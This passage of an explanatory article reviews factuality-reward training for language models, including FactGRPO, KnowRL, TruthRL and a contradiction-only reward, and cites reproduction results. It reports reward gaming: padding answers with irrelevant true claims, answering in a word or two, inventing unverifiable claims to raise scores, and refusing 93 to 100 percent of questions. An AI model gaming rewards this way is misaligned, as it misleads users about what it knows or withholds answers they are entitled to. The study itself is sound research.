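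Amatya and colleagues found more extreme cases when they reproduced FactGRPO. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, the trained model described only the profession and some famous garden designers. Its answer had a factuality term of 0.93, the same as an answer in which all 13 claims are supported. Its answer about the artist Kubota Beisen consisted of general remarks on Japanese art and received 0.74.

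These answers came from a first run that left out the relevance term by mistake. In a second run that included it, the reward still rose with the number of supported but irrelevant claims. The relevance term can add at most 0.1 to an answer's reward, and on average it added about 0.03 to a total of roughly 0.3.

However, the second run did not make such padding more common in biographies. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the average number of supported claims by 1.1 for the trained model and 1.4 for the original model. The language model that identified irrelevant claims removed too many, as human annotators agreed with only 55 percent of its removals. The reproduction shows that padding earns a high reward, but the original experiment gives better evidence that training increases padding.

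### Do the published gains hold up?

In FactGRPO's original results, precision on biographies rose from 25.9 to 47.1 percent, and supported claims per biography rose from 10.3 to 14.8. When Amatya and colleagues reproduced five training methods, none fully matched its published results.

They then tested their five trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on biographies, other factual prompts and two sets of short questions. The table shows the biography results, checked against web search.

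| Training method | Claims per biography | Supported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% |

No method gave a substantial gain over the untrained model. FAITH had the highest precision only because its model had learned to answer in a word or two. FactGRPO improved by a small but statistically significant 0.017 on a measure that combines precision with the number of supported claims, after irrelevant claims are removed. Even that gain was no longer significant when the researchers changed the number of claims they expected from a full answer.

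This is weak evidence against FactGRPO, because the reproduction used about a tenth of the original training steps and adjusted only a small set of added weights. It is also weak evidence about the incentive to omit undocumented details, because most of the change in the models came from an earlier stage, in which they imitated example answers. The reward-based or preference-based stage that followed changed them little. A longer run might have had a larger effect, good or bad.

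### Penalising only contradictions

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tried a reward that treats unresolved claims differently. A language model compares the whole answer with passages from web pages saved for that prompt. The reward is 0 if the model finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. The model's instructions explicitly allow information that the passages don't contain.

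The table compares three rewards for short answers about Rosdal. Each row after the first adds something to the three supported claims.

| Answer | FactGRPO's factuality term | Wang and colleagues' strict reward | Contradiction-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish, a botanist, published a moss catalogue | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Adds her real teaching job | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
| Adds the invented cello | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
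| Adds the wrong date, 1938 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds ten general truths about mosses | 0.93 | 1 | 1 |

Only the contradiction-only reward distinguishes the wrong date from the teaching job, and it doesn't penalise the cello. It also never increases when a model adds a claim. If each claim independently has a 2 percent chance of being contradicted, an answer with 30 claims has a 55 percent chance of earning the reward, compared with 77 percent for one with 13. This favours short answers, and Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the model became brief and uninformative unless they penalised it enough for moving away from its original behaviour.

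With that penalty, training cut Qwen3-8B's claims per biography from 30.0 to 13.6, while supported claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The share of claims without support fell from 76.2 to 45.8 percent, compared with 51.7 percent for a model trained on VeriScore's support counts.

After training, the model made about 16 fewer unsupported claims per biography, although the reward did not penalise missing support. The model probably could not distinguish the doubtful claims that a source would contradict from the others, so it learned to drop doubtful claims in general. But the evaluation gave contradicted and unresolved claims the same label, so it cannot show how many of the 16 were true.

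If no source can contradict anything about a person, every answer gets a reward of 1, whether it is true, invented or an admission of ignorance. The training method relies on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, so the model would learn nothing from such a prompt. ChatGPT's false claim that Arve Hjalmar Holmen was a murderer would probably have received the full reward before his complaint became public.

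The researchers also discarded training prompts for which they found fewer than three documents, so any caution about people like Rosdal or Holmen would have to carry over from better-documented subjects. Some caution seems to carry over to other tasks. On PopQA, a set of short questions about subjects of varying popularity, the trained model declined to answer 55 percent of the questions when allowed to, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22 to 40 percent.

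### Crediting an admission of ignorance

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for saying that it doesn't know. A correct answer to a short question scores +2, a refusal +1 and a wrong answer −1. Further terms reward the required format and the share of supported facts in the model's reasoning.

On 300 difficult factual questions from SimpleQA, this reduced one model's wrong answers from 78.0 to 57.7 percent and raised its refusals from 20.3 to 40.7 percent. The share of correct answers stayed at about 1.7 percent, so the model replaced wrong answers with refusals. When the researchers changed the reward for refusing to −1, wrong answers rose again to 78.7 percent.

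The size of the credit for refusing determines how sure a model should be before it answers. If it has a chance $p$ of being right, answering earns $2p-(1-p)=3p-1$ on average. Amatya and colleagues point out that this is less than the +1 for refusing whenever $p$ is below two-thirds. In several of their training runs, the refusal rate rose to between 97 and 100 percent, although a run that followed the published procedure avoided this.

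Ren and colleagues' released model also refused 93 percent of 500 SimpleQA questions when Amatya and colleagues tested it. It gave two correct answers, compared with nine from the model it was based on. Its reported accuracy was still higher, at 5.7 percent compared with 2.0 percent, because the calculation leaves out refusals.

Giving less credit for a refusal lowers the confidence a model needs before it should answer. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, so that training treats the two differently. If a correct answer earns +1, the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

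*KARL* (2026) describes a problem with fixed rewards of this kind. Early in training, a model's attempts at a hard question are often all wrong answers or refusals. Refusing then always scores above average, so the model can get stuck refusing before it finds any correct answers.

All these methods assume that someone knows the right answer. For a question about where Rosdal taught, a grader that relied on Wikipedia would have no answer to compare with. If it counted every undocumented answer as wrong, the two-thirds threshold would apply to $pk$, the chance that the answer is both true and documented. With a coverage of 0.10, a model certain of the school should still say it didn't know. The problem in *KARL* would also become more likely, because undocumented true answers would count as wrong.

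The same rule would work well for Holmen, giving the murder story −1 and an admission of ignorance +1. Rewarding such admissions protects a private person from invented accusations better than a reward based only on contradictions, but it also discourages the model from stating true facts that nobody has published online.

### Has anyone isolated the effect of merging the labels?

No one appears to have tested how merging contradicted and unresolved claims in the reward changes what models write about little-known people. Luo and colleagues came close by training four models with both VeriScore's support counts and the contradiction-only reward. The scores on biographies were similar.

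| Model | Untrained | Support counts | Contradiction-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.3 | 32.0 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.9 | 40.0 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.5 | 47.7 | 46.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.2 | 55.0 | 55.7 |

The similarity might mean that merging the labels matters little, but the two rewards also differ in that one gives partial credit and the other is all or nothing. The scores combine precision with the number of supported claims, so a model would lose points for keeping a true but undocumented detail.

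Chen, Asai and colleagues checked a model's answers claim by claim, as VeriScore does, but rewarded the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict instead of the share it supported. The model learned to add correct but less relevant statements, which made its answers less useful.

A model can also raise that reward by inventing claims that no source mentions, a weakness that would matter more for obscure people. The original sentence about Rosdal would score 5/6, or 0.83, because the evidence contradicts only the date. Adding ten invented hobbies would raise the score to 15/16, or 0.94. The researchers did not report separate results for well-documented and sparsely documented people, so it is not known whether their model learned to do this.
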